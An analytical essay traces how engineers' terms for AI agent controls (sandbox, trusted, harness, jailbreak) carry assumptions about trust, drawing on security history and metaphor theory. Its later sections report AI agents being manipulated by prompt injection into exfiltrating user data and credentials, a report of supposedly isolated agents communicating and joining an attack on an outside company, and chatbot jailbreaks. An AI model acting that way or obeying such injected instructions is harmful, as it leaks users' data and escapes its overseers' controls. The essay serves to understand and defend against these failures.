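# Sandbox, guardrail, harness, scaffold, jailbreak: what engineers' words for AI agents assume about trust

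## How a technical word can carry an assumption about trust

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as searching files, running code or sending messages. These actions can do harm, so the engineers who build agents also build controls, which limit, check or record what an agent does. Most of the names for these controls, and for the ways around them, are borrowed from outside computing. Engineers put an agent in a sandbox, give it guardrails, run it in a harness or on a scaffold, and try to stop people from jailbreaking it.

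Each of these words was in use before AI, in a setting where people already had a view about who could rely on whom. Builders expect a scaffold to hold them, and jailers assume that prisoners would leave if they could. When engineers borrow a word, some of that view may carry over. A manager who hears that a product "has guardrails" may picture a steel barrier that stops the car whatever the driver does, when the product has only written instructions that the model usually follows. Or the manager may picture no barrier at all and just ask what the guardrails are. Technical people routinely use dead metaphors without harm. Finding the assumption in a word is therefore a separate and easier task than finding out whether it affects what people build.

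### The parts of an agent and the parties around it

Engineers don't agree on the names for an agent's parts. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began when one of its writers came back from a research conference asking why everybody explained "harness" and "scaffold" differently. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. By itself it answers once and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls. An ordinary program runs it in a loop. The program calls the model, carries out any action specified in the output, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The agent's tools are the actions available to it, such as a web search or a code interpreter. The context is all the text the model receives at a given step, including the standing instructions (the system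 prompt), descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and any documents the loop has fetched. The model, program, tools and context together make up the agent.

The model never sends an email itself. It produces text that amounts to a request to send one, and the surrounding program then sends it or doesn't. This matters for trust because engineers can put a control between the request and the act.

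Suppose someone at a small firm has an assistant that can read their email, send email and run code. It sorts the morning's mail, answers routine requests and adds up invoices that arrive as spreadsheets. Its privileges, meaning what the system lets it read, change or send, are broad. Five parties affect what it does. The developer trained the model. The operator built the assistant on that model and wrote its standing instructions. The user owns the mailbox. The fourth party is everyone who writes to the user, because their messages also enter the model's context. Security engineers call such text untrusted content. The fifth party is the model, though counting it as a party doesn't imply that it is a person. It counts because an engineer has to decide how far to rely on its output, which may rest on a misreading or serve an end that nobody asked for.

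Each of these five parties can distrust almost any of the others. The operator may worry about a user who wants the assistant to send spam, and the user may worry about an operator who keeps copies of the user's mail. A design that protects well against one party may offer no protection against another.

Suppose the operator wants the assistant never to send mail outside the firm. The operator can write that rule into the system prompt, which is a cooperative control because it works only if the model follows the rule. Alternatively, the operator can set the mail server to refuse outside addresses for anything sent from the assistant's account. This is an enforced control, because it works whatever text the model produces. Enforced controls fail too, usually because somebody has left another route open. This assistant can run code, for instance, and its code may be able to reach the network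 without using the mail server. The server's rule also blocks a polite reply to a customer along with a leak of the firm's accounts, whereas the operator can instruct the model in writing to tell the two apart. Most operators will want some of each kind of control, and it is important that the people involved know which is which, which is harder when one word covers both.

### Metaphors, problems and imagined users

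*Metaphors we live by* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003; first published in 1980) is the standard source for the idea that borrowed words affect how people think and act as well as how they speak. Its best-known example is the metaphor of argument as war. English speakers attack positions, shoot down claims, and win or lose arguments. Lakoff and Johnson asked readers to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, in which the partners aim for a balanced and pleasing performance. People there would behave differently when they disagreed, and an outsider might not recognise that they were arguing at all.

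For engineering words, the more useful part of the book is about what a metaphor hides by drawing attention to one side of a thing. People busy defending a position can forget that their opponent is giving up time to try to understand them. Lakoff and Johnson's subtler case, taken from the linguist Michael Reddy, is the habit of talking about words as containers. A speaker puts an idea into words and sends it to a hearer, who takes it out. This puts the meaning in the sentence itself, whoever says it. But the request "Please sit in the apple juice seat" made sense only to a guest who could see a table with three glasses of orange juice and one of apple. And a call for new sources of energy means one thing from the president of an oil company and another from the president of an environmental group. The email assistant faces the same difficulty, because "Forward last month's invoices to this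 address" is an instruction if the user typed it but only part of an email if a stranger did.

Lakoff and Johnson added that a metaphor never fits completely. People talk of spending and wasting time, but there are no time banks, and nobody can get back an hour that went on a failed project. Every technical metaphor also fits imperfectly, so an imperfect fit is no objection to it.

Lakoff and Johnson's evidence is weaker than their conclusion, though. As they acknowledge, it consists mainly of English sentences. A list of warlike phrases shows that people talk about argument as combat, but not that the phrases make them argue combatively. People who already argue that way would pick up such phrases anyway. Lakoff and Johnson would presumably reply that a metaphor has most influence when speakers have stopped noticing it. That may be true, but it also makes the influence hard to observe.

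Donald Schön, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a narrower claim that is easier to apply to design. His chapter *Generative metaphor* (Schön, 1993; first published in 1979) argues that metaphors carry a whole outlook from one area of experience to another, and that these outlooks help to "set the problems we later try to solve". Schön was writing about social policy. In a passage quoted in UIA's *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, he said its essential difficulties lie more in setting problems than in solving them. In his example, officials who see a slum as a blight or a disease will look for a matching cure, even surgery. Someone who saw the same streets as short of repairs would presumably start by asking how much the landlords spend.

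A word therefore has its effect before anyone has compared solutions. An engineer who sees the email assistant as something to contain will list the ways it could get out, while a colleague who sees it as something to instruct will draft a better system prompt. Both may do the work very well, and a reviewer who checked it against the problem as stated would find no mistake.

Hardware can also carry assumptions about people, even when no striking word is involved. The sociologist Madeleine Akrich showed this in her chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). Designers, she wrote, imagine users with particular skills, motives and tastes, and build that picture into what they make. She called the result a script because, as with a film script, users may not play the parts written for them.

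Akrich's main case was a solar lighting kit that a French government agency promoted for use in poorer countries. The kit consisted of a panel, a battery and a lamp, and looked simple in France. In Africa, Akrich found that people could not fit it to rooms of different sizes, because the wires came in fixed lengths with nonstandard plugs. Shops outside the capital did not stock the right tubes or the watertight batteries. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach. The contractor who installed the kit forbade users to call a local electrician, in case someone used to alternating current connected the direct-current panel the wrong way round, and promised to visit twice a year for repairs.

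The designers made these choices deliberately. Long wires would have reduced the kit's performance, and alternating current would have required a transformer that used much of the power. They chose the odd plugs and sealed batteries to keep people from interfering with the equipment, and left out a separate switch because it might have given people a way into the circuit. They wanted a kit that would work under all circumstances because their clients were the agency that donated it and the government that received it, not the people who used the lamp. Akrich wrote that the resulting kit "would tolerate only a docile user". She also wrote that such objects establish a "geography of responsibilities", meaning who must do what and who takes the blame.

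Program code adds another difficulty, because programmers can give a piece of code any name. In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what the programmer hopes the code will do. A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was meant to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 instead, then seeing whether the researcher could persuade anyone that G0034 understood anything.

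The advice also applies to controls. A programmer working on the email assistant might write a function called "check_message_is_safe" that looks for three forbidden phrases. Colleagues who see that name elsewhere in the code have little reason to open the function. If it were called G0034, they would have to read it to learn what it does. Nobody could maintain a large program full of such names, so McDermott's proposal is more useful for testing a name than as a regular practice.

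Renaming may also do less than one would hope. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a set of notes on the term, pairs it with an observation by Philip Agre, another critic of AI from within the field. Agre argued that a new technical method with a new vocabulary can seldom do much alone; it needs other methods around it, and the established ones tend to pull it back toward the old mechanisms and ways of talking. If he is right, when a team adopts a better word for a control but keeps its old tools, the word may drift back to its old meaning.

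### "Trusted" and "trustworthy"

In computer security, a "trusted" part of a system is one that the rest relies on, so its failure can break the security of the whole. Calling a part trusted is therefore closer to a warning than to the compliment it would be in ordinary English. A part that deserves this reliance is called "trustworthy". Lee (2024), which introduces work on trustworthy computing at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, defines a trusted system as one "whose failure allows a security policy to be broken" and describes this kind of trust as blind faith.

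The usage took shape around American military computers. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the concern with computer security to the time-sharing machines of the 1960s, which held several people's programs and data in memory at once. Universities mainly needed to stop one program from accidentally overwriting another, but the armed services also needed protection against deliberate attack. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computing conference that programs, and by extension the people who ran them, "must be considered to be hostile". *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, makes the same distinction when it separates security from the rest of systems engineering, which deals with "error and mischance rather than malice".

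If every program may be hostile, something other than the programs has to control access to the data. The Air Force's answer was the security kernel, a small core of software that handles every request for access. One demonstration kernel had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, few enough that people could hope to check them all. Roger Schell, the officer behind the idea, described what an enforced control is supposed to do when he said in 1979 that a kernel that followed its mathematical model would permit no compromise "regardless of what program uses it or how it is used".

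The model, which David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at the Mitre Corporation, has two core rules. A program may not read anything classified above its clearance. And while a program is reading secret material, it may not write to anything classified lower. Paper offices had never spelled out the second rule because everybody assumed a cleared clerk wouldn't copy a secret into an open file. But a program might do so if an enemy had hidden extra instructions in it.

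The spooler, the program that manages a printer's queue, must be able to read top-secret files, so it needs top-secret clearance. But the second rule then forbids it to send an unclassified memo to an unclassified printer. Unless they built a separate path to the printer for every level of secrecy, the designers had to exempt the spooler from the rule and rely on it not to mix the levels up. They called such programs "trusted subjects", but they trusted the spooler because they needed to print, not because they had improved it. MacKenzie and Pottinger explain that the exemption added to the work of proof, because the designers still had to show that the trusted subjects were trustworthy, even under attack.

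The proofs were slow to produce. Researchers at SRI International in California began a "Provably Secure Operating System" in 1973 and wrote a 400-page specification. In their 1980 report, they suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". A group at the University of California at Los Angeles verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel and never finished the rest.

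The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book because of its cover, made the vocabulary official. It named all the mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy the "trusted computing base". It also said that in the strongest products most of the other components "can be completely untrusted". Here, "untrusted" means that a component's failure would not break the policy, so even an excellent component can be untrusted. A good designer wants as many untrusted components as possible.

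In the Orange Book, however, "trusted" meant more than relied upon. The document was meant to measure how much trust could be placed in a system. It sorted products into classes, from D for minimal protection up to A1, and required makers to document the basis for trusting each mechanism so that outsiders could examine the evidence. Lee's "blind faith" describes a component's position in a system quite well, but not a product that had earned a high rating. The department used "trusted" for both, and a buyer might easily have assumed that a "trusted" product was safe to use anywhere. The criteria warn against this assumption, stating that a finished product evaluation did not amount to approval for any particular setting and that the officials who approved a system for use stayed responsible for its security.

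The email assistant is in the same position as the spooler. It reads private mail and writes to the outside world, a combination that Bell and LaPadula's second rule forbids. Whoever connects it to the mailbox grants it an exemption, which makes the model trusted in the technical sense, however reliable anyone thinks it is. The spooler was a small enough program that a determined team might hope to prove it correct, but nobody has such a proof for a large language model. The Department of Defense criteria do offer the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the privileges its task requires, so that accidents and misuse do less damage. If the user only wants the mail sorted, the assistant does not need permission to send any.

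### Four questions and three grades of evidence

Four questions bring out the assumption about trust in a word for a control:

1. Who is under suspicion?
2. Who gets the protection?
3. Does the protection need the agent's cooperation?
4. Who answers for a failure?

The same questions apply to older machinery, with the user or the program in the agent's place. The designers of the lighting kit distrusted the user and the local electrician. They were protecting the equipment, and through it the makers' reputation with the agency that paid. The nonstandard plug was an enforced control because it kept people out whether or not they agreed with it, whereas the ban on local repairs worked only as long as the user obeyed. The contractor, who visited twice a year, was responsible for failures.

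To protect the owners of classified information, the designers treated every program as suspect except the ones they exempted. Once they had lifted the second rule for the "trusted" spooler, only the spooler's own correct behaviour kept secrets out of the wrong queue. The word "trusted" therefore marked a place where the designers relied on a program's cooperation, in a system that otherwise used enforced controls. Somebody who took the word as praise would have looked for weaknesses everywhere except the spooler.

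Answers to the four questions describe a word but don't establish whether it ever changed a design. Three kinds of evidence bear on that. The weakest is that what engineers built matches what the word would lead one to expect. Such matches are easy to find but prove little, because engineers often build first and then pick a name that suits the result. Stronger evidence comes from practitioners who report that a word misled them or their colleagues, as in McDermott's essay. These reports at least identify a mistake and who made it, though people who write about bad names have seldom counted the ones that did no harm. The strongest evidence is a test in which somebody changes only the word and finds that the design changes too. Experiments on metaphor are meant to meet this standard.

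Akrich's study is a useful check on all three. It documents in detail how suspicion of users shaped a piece of equipment without any metaphor being involved. The plugs would have kept the electrician out whatever they were called. What the client wanted and what the parts cost may explain a design that seems to come from a word.

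## Sandbox: from faulty modules to untrusted agents

In computing, a sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can run with little or no effect on anything outside. Engineers were working on how to restrict programs this way well before they used the word. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, described the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973).

Lampson imagined a customer who gives private data to a "service", a program that belongs to somebody else. If the service did the job badly, the customer would at least have the wrong results as evidence for a claim. But the service might also leak the data to its owner, probably without the customer ever knowing. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

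The problem is hard because a service can leak a customer's data in many ways. It can write the data to a file that its owner reads later. It can encode the data in the customer's bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It can also speed up and slow down its use of the machine in a pattern that another program can detect. Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, would forbid a confined program to call any other program. He called this rule "quite impractical", since it would have to cover even innocent-looking requests to the operating system, which can also carry a message. The customer therefore has to trust the part of the operating system that handles those requests, and Lampson warned that a trustworthy one is hard to write.

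### How software fault isolation works

The word "sandboxing" entered the research literature in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993), which had the more modest aim of stopping bugs from spreading. For example, the desktop publishing program Quark XPress ran extensions that customers bought from other firms. A bug in an extension could corrupt Quark's own data, and customers would then think Quark was unreliable because "end-users do not distinguish among sources of system failure". The database program POSTGRES had a similar weakness because it let users add code for new kinds of data, such as geometric shapes, and a fault in that code could disrupt another user's query.

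The usual remedy was to give each module, or part of a program, its own address space, a range of memory that the hardware protects. This worked, but a call between address spaces often took at least a hundred times as long as an ordinary call. Wahbe and colleagues instead kept all the modules in one address space and altered the code of the ones they called "distrusted".

Every location in memory has a numbered address. A distrusted module gets one block of memory for its code and another for its data, and all the addresses in a block begin with the same digits. The system then looks for instructions that write to memory or jump to another part of the code. If it cannot verify in advance that an instruction will stay inside the right block, it inserts two others just before that instruction. The first clears the opening digits of the target address, and the second fills in those of the module's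 own block.

Suppose the module's data addresses, written in decimal, all begin with 47, and a bug makes the module write to address 82105. The inserted instructions change the address to 47105. The module still writes to the wrong place, but it can damage only its own data. Wahbe and colleagues called this sandboxing the address and noted that it does not catch the error. They also described a slower method that stops the program at the faulty instruction, which helps programmers find the bug.

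A module might also jump past the inserted instructions and land directly on the write. To prevent this, the system reserves a few of the processor's registers, its small, fast storage slots, for addresses it has already corrected. Every risky write or jump must use one of these registers. A separate program checks the finished code and rejects any module that breaks these rules.

On the test programs, sandboxing added about 4 percent to the running time, but this basic version still let a module read anything in the application's memory. Leaving reads unrestricted makes sense if the worry is careless code, since a bug seldom does harm by reading, but a module designed to spy needs only to read. Wahbe and colleagues also measured a version that restricted reading, which added an average of about 22 percent to the running time on one type of machine and 18 percent on the other. Whether the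 extra protection was worth the slowdown depended on what the developer was afraid of. Thirty years later, the programmer Patrick Dubroy (2023) still thought it worth pointing out that "the original pitch for sandboxing was about reliability, not security".

### From careless programs to hostile ones

In 1996 another group at the University of California at Berkeley used "sandbox" for protection against attackers. In *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) started from the fact that cooperating researchers, who had once had the internet almost to themselves, now shared it with "pranksters, crackers, and business competitors".

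Web browsers of the time passed downloaded documents to helper programs such as ghostscript, which displayed them. The people who wrote these helpers were honest, but the programs were large and full of bugs, and an attacker could write a document that used a bug to take control of the program. Goldberg and colleagues therefore distrusted the helpers for what they read. The email assistant faces the same risk whenever a stranger writes to its user.

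Their system, Janus, let a helper run normally but intercepted its requests to the operating system, such as those to open a file or connect to another computer. They reasoned that a program can do little harm if the operating system doesn't carry out its harmful requests. Janus refused any request that no rule explicitly allowed. Under the sample rules, a helper could work in one directory, read a few shared files, draw in its own window, and do little else. Janus had about 2,100 lines of code, while ghostscript had more than 60,000, so an expert had some chance of checking Janus thoroughly. The designers of security kernels had also kept their code small so that it could be checked.

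Goldberg and colleagues defined sandboxing as confining a program to a restricted environment "within which it has free reign". They credited the word to Wahbe and colleagues but said they had been "actually solving a different problem". Wahbe's 1993 system protected the sound parts of an application from a faulty part, while Goldberg's system, Janus, protected a user's files and account from a program that an attacker might control. Janus did nothing to protect that program from its own bugs.

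At about the same time, Java's applets made hostile code a concern for a much larger public. An applet was a small program that a web page could start on a visitor's computer. *The Base Java Security Model*, a chapter of Gary McGraw and Edward Felten's book *Securing Java* (1999), explains that this happened automatically, without the user's approval and sometimes without the user's knowledge. People couldn't be expected to think about security before opening each page, so Java's designers built restrictions into the system that ran the applets. Users would then "not need to worry too much about security". Even in the 1990s, then, people offered the sandbox as a reason not to ask the user. Microsoft's rival system, ActiveX, gave its programs complete power over the machine, so users had to decide whether to trust whoever had signed each one. A user who accepted a harmful ActiveX program bore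 part of the blame, whereas the sandbox's makers were at fault if an applet did the same harm.

Writers on Java also used the image of a playground. Artima's *Java's Security Architecture*, an article on a site for programmers, states, "A Java program must play only inside its sandbox." Another version of the text states that Java's security protects people from hostile programs "(and bugs in otherwise benevolent programs)", so bugs, the main worry in 1993, appear only in parentheses.

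The strict version of the Java sandbox did not last, because it kept applets from doing useful things. Gong, Mueller and colleagues (1997), in *Going Beyond the Sandbox*, presented a new design in which a configurable policy could grant particular privileges to particular code. By 1999 McGraw and Felten could describe the original sandbox as the default. The sandbox was also hard to build well. Krzyzanowski (2020), in a set of teaching notes called *Application Sandboxing*, calls the task "deceptively simple" and mentions more than twenty years of bugs.

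Software fault isolation kept its name when engineers began using it for untrusted code as well as faulty modules. Two of its inventors, with Oliver Sharp, used it in *Omniware*, a system for running downloaded code in web pages. *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (McCamant and Morrisett, 2006) introduced it as a way of running untrusted code securely, and *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) described how Google engineers built it into a browser. The technique could be reused this way because it never depended on the program's motives. For the same reason, you can't tell from the word "sandbox" alone whether a designer was worried about bugs, spies or poisoned documents.

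### Attempts to define the word

*A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, a 2016 review in PeerJ Computer Science, tried to settle what researchers meant by "sandbox". The reviewers picked the five security and operating-system conferences that had published most of the sandboxing papers they already knew. They read every title in ten years of proceedings, then the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of likely papers. They kept only papers presenting a new, automated design that would work on a reasonable number of real programs.

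The reviewers found 101 possible papers, but only 49 used the word "sandbox" and only 14 defined it clearly enough to classify. Seven definitions were about isolation, which keeps a program apart from everything else, and seven were about enforcing a policy on what the program may do. Software fault isolation appeared in both groups. The reviewers concluded that the two groups described different sides of one idea, and proposed that a sandbox is an "encapsulation mechanism that is used to impose a security policy" on software components. They preferred "encapsulation" to "isolation" because a component in a sandbox usually has to cooperate with the rest of the system.

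More than half of the candidate papers described something like a sandbox without using the word, so researchers evidently did not need the metaphor to arrive at the design.

The review's final sample included nearly 70 sandbox designs. The papers for all but four measured how much the sandbox slowed programs down, but there was much less evidence that the sandboxes were secure. Only six papers proved that a mechanism with a fixed policy was correct. Another 29 used one kind of test and relied on argument for the rest. The reviewers often found that this argument amounted to "Our sandbox is secure because the design is secure". Of the 42 cases in which a security claim was tested, 22 used data that was not public, so other researchers could not compare the results. Testing of speed improved over the decade, but testing of security showed no trend.

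The reviewers relied on their own reading of the papers and did not measure how often two readers agreed. They also found that people had adopted only four of the designs or their techniques, so we can learn little from their results about the sandboxes in commercial products. But the finding matters for the general case for sandboxes. As the reviewers state it, when a program is too complicated to check, engineers can put it in a sandbox and check the sandbox, which is simpler, but this argument works only if somebody does check the sandbox.

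### Coding agents and the offer of fewer questions

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents that can read files, edit them and run commands on a programmer's own computer. Both companies supply a sandbox.

OpenAI's Codex documentation lists three common "sandbox modes". In "read-only" mode, Codex can look at files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In "workspace-write" mode, the default for local work, it can also edit files in the current project and run routine commands there. In "danger-full-access" mode, it runs with no sandbox restrictions, so one of the "sandbox modes" is to have no sandbox. Users can at least tell from that mode's name that it is risky. The documentation presents these settings as a way to decide "how much autonomy Codex gets by default". When OpenAI described how it runs Codex internally, the configuration it published allowed only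 the first two modes.

OpenAI's *Permissions*, a separate page, lists almost the same three choices but calls them "permission profiles". "Sandbox" suggests a place and "permission" suggests something a person grants, but the boundaries hardly differ. This fits the view that engineers' choice of word makes little difference to what they build, but it is only one example, and the engineers may simply have been describing existing software.

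*Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) explains why Anthropic built a sandbox for Claude Code. Claude Code had been asking for approval before most of its actions. This slowed people down, and after enough requests they could start clicking "approve" without paying close attention, which Anthropic called approval fatigue. The sandbox limited in advance which files Claude could change and which servers it could contact, so that it could work more freely within those limits. Anthropic said both limits were necessary, because an agent with open network access could send private files out, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

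Anthropic's later account, *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), reports that the change reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent. It also reports that users had been approving roughly 93 percent of the requests they saw, and says that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight."

Neither figure measures safety. People might approve most requests because they have stopped reading them or because most of the requests are harmless. A drop in the number of requests doesn't show how many of the missing ones would have prevented an accident. Anthropic's case is still reasonable, because a limit that always applies may well protect people better than a request they no longer read. But it depends on the sandbox covering the same dangers as the requests did. For example, a sandbox that lets the agent write anywhere in the project folder doesn't prevent it from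 deleting a week's work, which a user who had to approve every file change could have refused.

Convenience was also part of the appeal. Anthropic's product documentation lists three drawbacks of constant approval: approval fatigue, lost productivity and limited autonomy. Only the first is about security. Anthropic also used its sandboxing announcement to launch a version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers. Simon Willison, a programmer who tried it, noticed that Anthropic was presenting a new product as part of its sandboxing strategy, and thought the benefit for the kind of task he had given it was entirely convenience. The two aims don't necessarily conflict, but someone who hears "sandbox" purely as a safety word will miss that it is also meant to make agents more convenient to use.

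### Where the playground image fails

What happens in a playground sandbox doesn't matter much afterwards, but people want a useful agent to produce something that will leave the sandbox. A coding agent, for example, writes code that somebody will later run elsewhere, often with far more privileges than the agent had. The sandbox limits what the agent can do while writing that code, but does not check whether the code is any good.

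The files inside are usually real as well. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. But Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could damage anything in the folder the user has shared, and the user shared it because it contains the files needed for the task.

Engineers can more easily keep passwords and other credentials out of the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, when Codex runs in the cloud, the system makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. On Anthropic's servers, a program outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub credentials. It checks each request from Claude, including whether Claude is sending code to the permitted place, before attaching the credentials. The agent therefore cannot steal them, though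 it may still misuse whatever authority the checks allow.

Network connections are the hardest part. Codex keeps network access off by default, which is close to the playground ideal, but an agent that has to download software or look something up needs a connection. The usual compromise is an allowlist of approved destinations. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that its sandbox would fully isolate even a successful attack through text that Claude read. Outside researchers later reported that Claude Cowork had followed instructions hidden in a file and sent a user's data to a destination on its allowlist. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The destination was on the list because the product could not function without it.

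Anthropic's engineers concluded that they had been wrong to treat an allowlist only as a filter on destinations, because each entry also allowed the agent to do everything it could do at that destination. Here practitioners report being misled by an idea, but the idea was about allowlists, and nothing in their account suggests that the word "sandbox" caused the mistake.

Lampson described a similar problem, in which the service's bill was a legitimate message that the owner had to receive but could still carry stolen data. Goldberg and colleagues also saw the difficulty. They wrote that Janus could successfully run only programs that "do not legitimately need many privileges", and they expected trouble with web browsers, which need broad network access. An agent that reads mail, runs code and looks things up online is much more like a browser than a document viewer.

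The playground comparison also fails on supervision. The PeerJ reviewers observed that the sides of a sandbox make children easier to watch, but sandboxing has become a reason to watch coding agents less. Claude Cowork's virtual machine also shut out the monitoring software that companies use to spot attacks on their computers. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of events afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

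Some practitioners evidently think the word "sandbox" can promise too much. The software firm makandra warns in its note *Claude Code Sandbox* that the feature is no security boundary against malicious code, and advises readers to "Treat it as guardrails, not a jail". One reason is that, in the automatic mode makandra describes, a command that fails inside the sandbox runs again outside it under the user's ordinary permission settings. If those settings already allow the command, nobody has to confirm it. Although makandra doesn't report that anyone was misled, it presumably saw some need for the warning.

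### What a sandbox does not have to assume

Despite the word's association with playgrounds, a sandbox is an enforced control, so it assumes less about the model than most alternatives do. Even a filter will miss some attacks if it is itself a model. Anthropic reports that on one test of resistance to malicious instructions, attackers succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model in about 0.1 percent of single attempts, but in about 5 to 6 percent of cases when they could adapt their approach over 100 attempts. Repeated attempts to persuade the model do not weaken a rule that blocks a network connection.

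The designer of a sandbox doesn't have to decide who or what might cause harm. Anthropic points out that a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an outside attacker or a model that finds an unexpected way to finish its task. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, one of its researchers tricked a colleague into giving Claude a malicious prompt, and Claude sent secret credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 repeated runs. The model's own defences did little because they are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections would have prevented the leak.

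Enforcement can fail too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and joined an attack on an outside company. At Anthropic, the widely used isolation software proved dependable, but the company's own program for deciding which connections to allow failed.

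A sandbox for the email assistant also reaches its limit at those decisions. The operator could block every destination except the mail server, and nothing the model wrote would lift the block. But the assistant has to send mail, so the firm would still depend on the model for the content of each message.

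## Jailbreak: from phone owners to chatbot users

By the early 1990s, engineers were also calling a place to confine a program a "jail", which sounds much less friendly than "sandbox". They made these jails with chroot, short for "change root", a command the operating system Unix has had since 1979. It makes one folder serve as a program's entire file system. Files elsewhere on the machine still exist, but the program has no way to refer to them. Bill Cheswick, a security researcher at Bell Labs, set up a jail in 1991 to keep an intruder busy while he watched what the intruder did.

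A program with the powers of root, the administrator's account, could get out of chroot. In 2000 FreeBSD, a free operating system descended from Unix, gained a stronger version called "jail", written by Poul-Henning Kamp. A company that rented out space on its computers could now give each customer root's powers only inside a jail.

In all these cases the machine's owner sets up the jail, and people who use the term take the owner's side, treating an escape as a security failure. The word "jail" is harsher than the practice, since the hosting company's customers had done nothing wrong and were paying for the service.

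### Phone owners against Apple

Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007. Owners could not install other companies' programs on it, and a computer connected by cable could reach only one folder of the phone's files. Within weeks programmers got around these limits, and they called this jailbreaking. The name probably came from Unix. The iPhone's operating system descends from Unix, the programmers knew Unix well, and the single folder worked much like a chroot jail. But "jailbreak" was already an ordinary word for an escape from prison, and whoever first applied it to the phone may have had nothing more technical in mind.

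With Apple as the jailer, people who used the word now usually sided with whoever broke out. It was less clear who the prisoner was. The restrictions technically applied to software, but the person with the grievance was the owner, who had paid for a computer and could not decide what ran on it.

In July 2010, phone owners in the United States won a limited legal right to jailbreak their phones. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works, including a phone's software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for one for phone owners, and Apple opposed it. The Librarian allowed owners to get around the locks to run programs they had lawfully obtained. The Copyright Office had advised that this was fair use, and that Apple's objection to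 unapproved programs had little to do with its interests as a copyright holder. The exemption didn't cover distributing jailbreaking tools, and Apple could still refuse to repair an altered phone.

Apple had a reasonable point about safety, because the restrictions that annoyed owners also protected them. In November 2009 a worm spread among jailbroken iPhones whose owners had left a standard password unchanged. It did little except replace the background picture with a photograph of the singer Rick Astley, but a more harmful program could have spread the same way. The word "jailbreak" makes the protection easy to forget, because few people think of a jail as protecting its inmates.

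### What is locked in a chatbot?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within days users were trading prompts that got it to answer questions it normally refused. They called these jailbreaks too. The developer had taken Apple's place and the user had taken the phone owner's, though the user didn't own the chatbot and at most had a subscription. The word also suggested that the model was the prisoner, and that the user was freeing a franker character supposedly hidden behind the polite assistant.

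In 2023 some people who discussed AI safety online objected to the word "jailbreak" because it suggests that something in the model was locked up. They argued that a language model contains patterns from a huge range of human writing, both kind and cruel. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it usually produces the character of a careful assistant. A user who gets a different character has reached another part of the same collection of patterns, and the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, haven't changed. On this view, the dangerous character is no truer than the polite one, so its outbursts don't show what the AI is really like.

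Others replied that everybody used the word in the phone sense, to mean a way past limits that somebody had set on purpose. The critics said this didn't fit either, because the user swaps the developer's limits for unknown ones. A chatbot playing a character invented to break rules, they said, may also be bad at ordinary tasks. But a jailbroken phone can be unstable too, so this objection doesn't invalidate the comparison.

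Another group disliked the word for nearly the opposite reason. If a researcher gets a chatbot to call them an enemy, the word "jailbreak" implies that the researcher did something unfair, but the exchange may have shown that the chatbot was never reliably friendly. The group wanted people to call such a model misaligned, meaning that it does not behave as its developers intended, and to stop blaming whoever discovered the problem.

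The critics are right about the model, because a jailbroken phone stays altered, while the next person to use a jailbroken chatbot gets the same model as before. Their criticism applies less well to the products that developers now sell. By 2026 developers were surrounding their strongest models with classifiers, separate and smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block some of them. A classifier can stop an answer that the model would otherwise give. It makes mistakes, but it is much closer to a lock than the model's trained refusals are. "Jailbreak" covers getting past either one, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether a cooperative control or a filter failed.

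### The developer's line

Policy researchers and developers mostly don't share phone owners' sympathy for jailbreakers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats a jailbreak as a way to trick a model into answering requests for information "the developer considers dangerous." Anthropic defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards" and grades them by what they give an attacker.

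Under definitions like these, the developer is the authority and the user is the adversary. They suit people who test safeguards, who need a fixed rule before they can count how often someone breaks it. But they apply whether or not the rule is right, so a teacher who gets past a filter to discuss a massacre with a history class has jailbroken the model, as has a criminal who gets past it to write ransomware.

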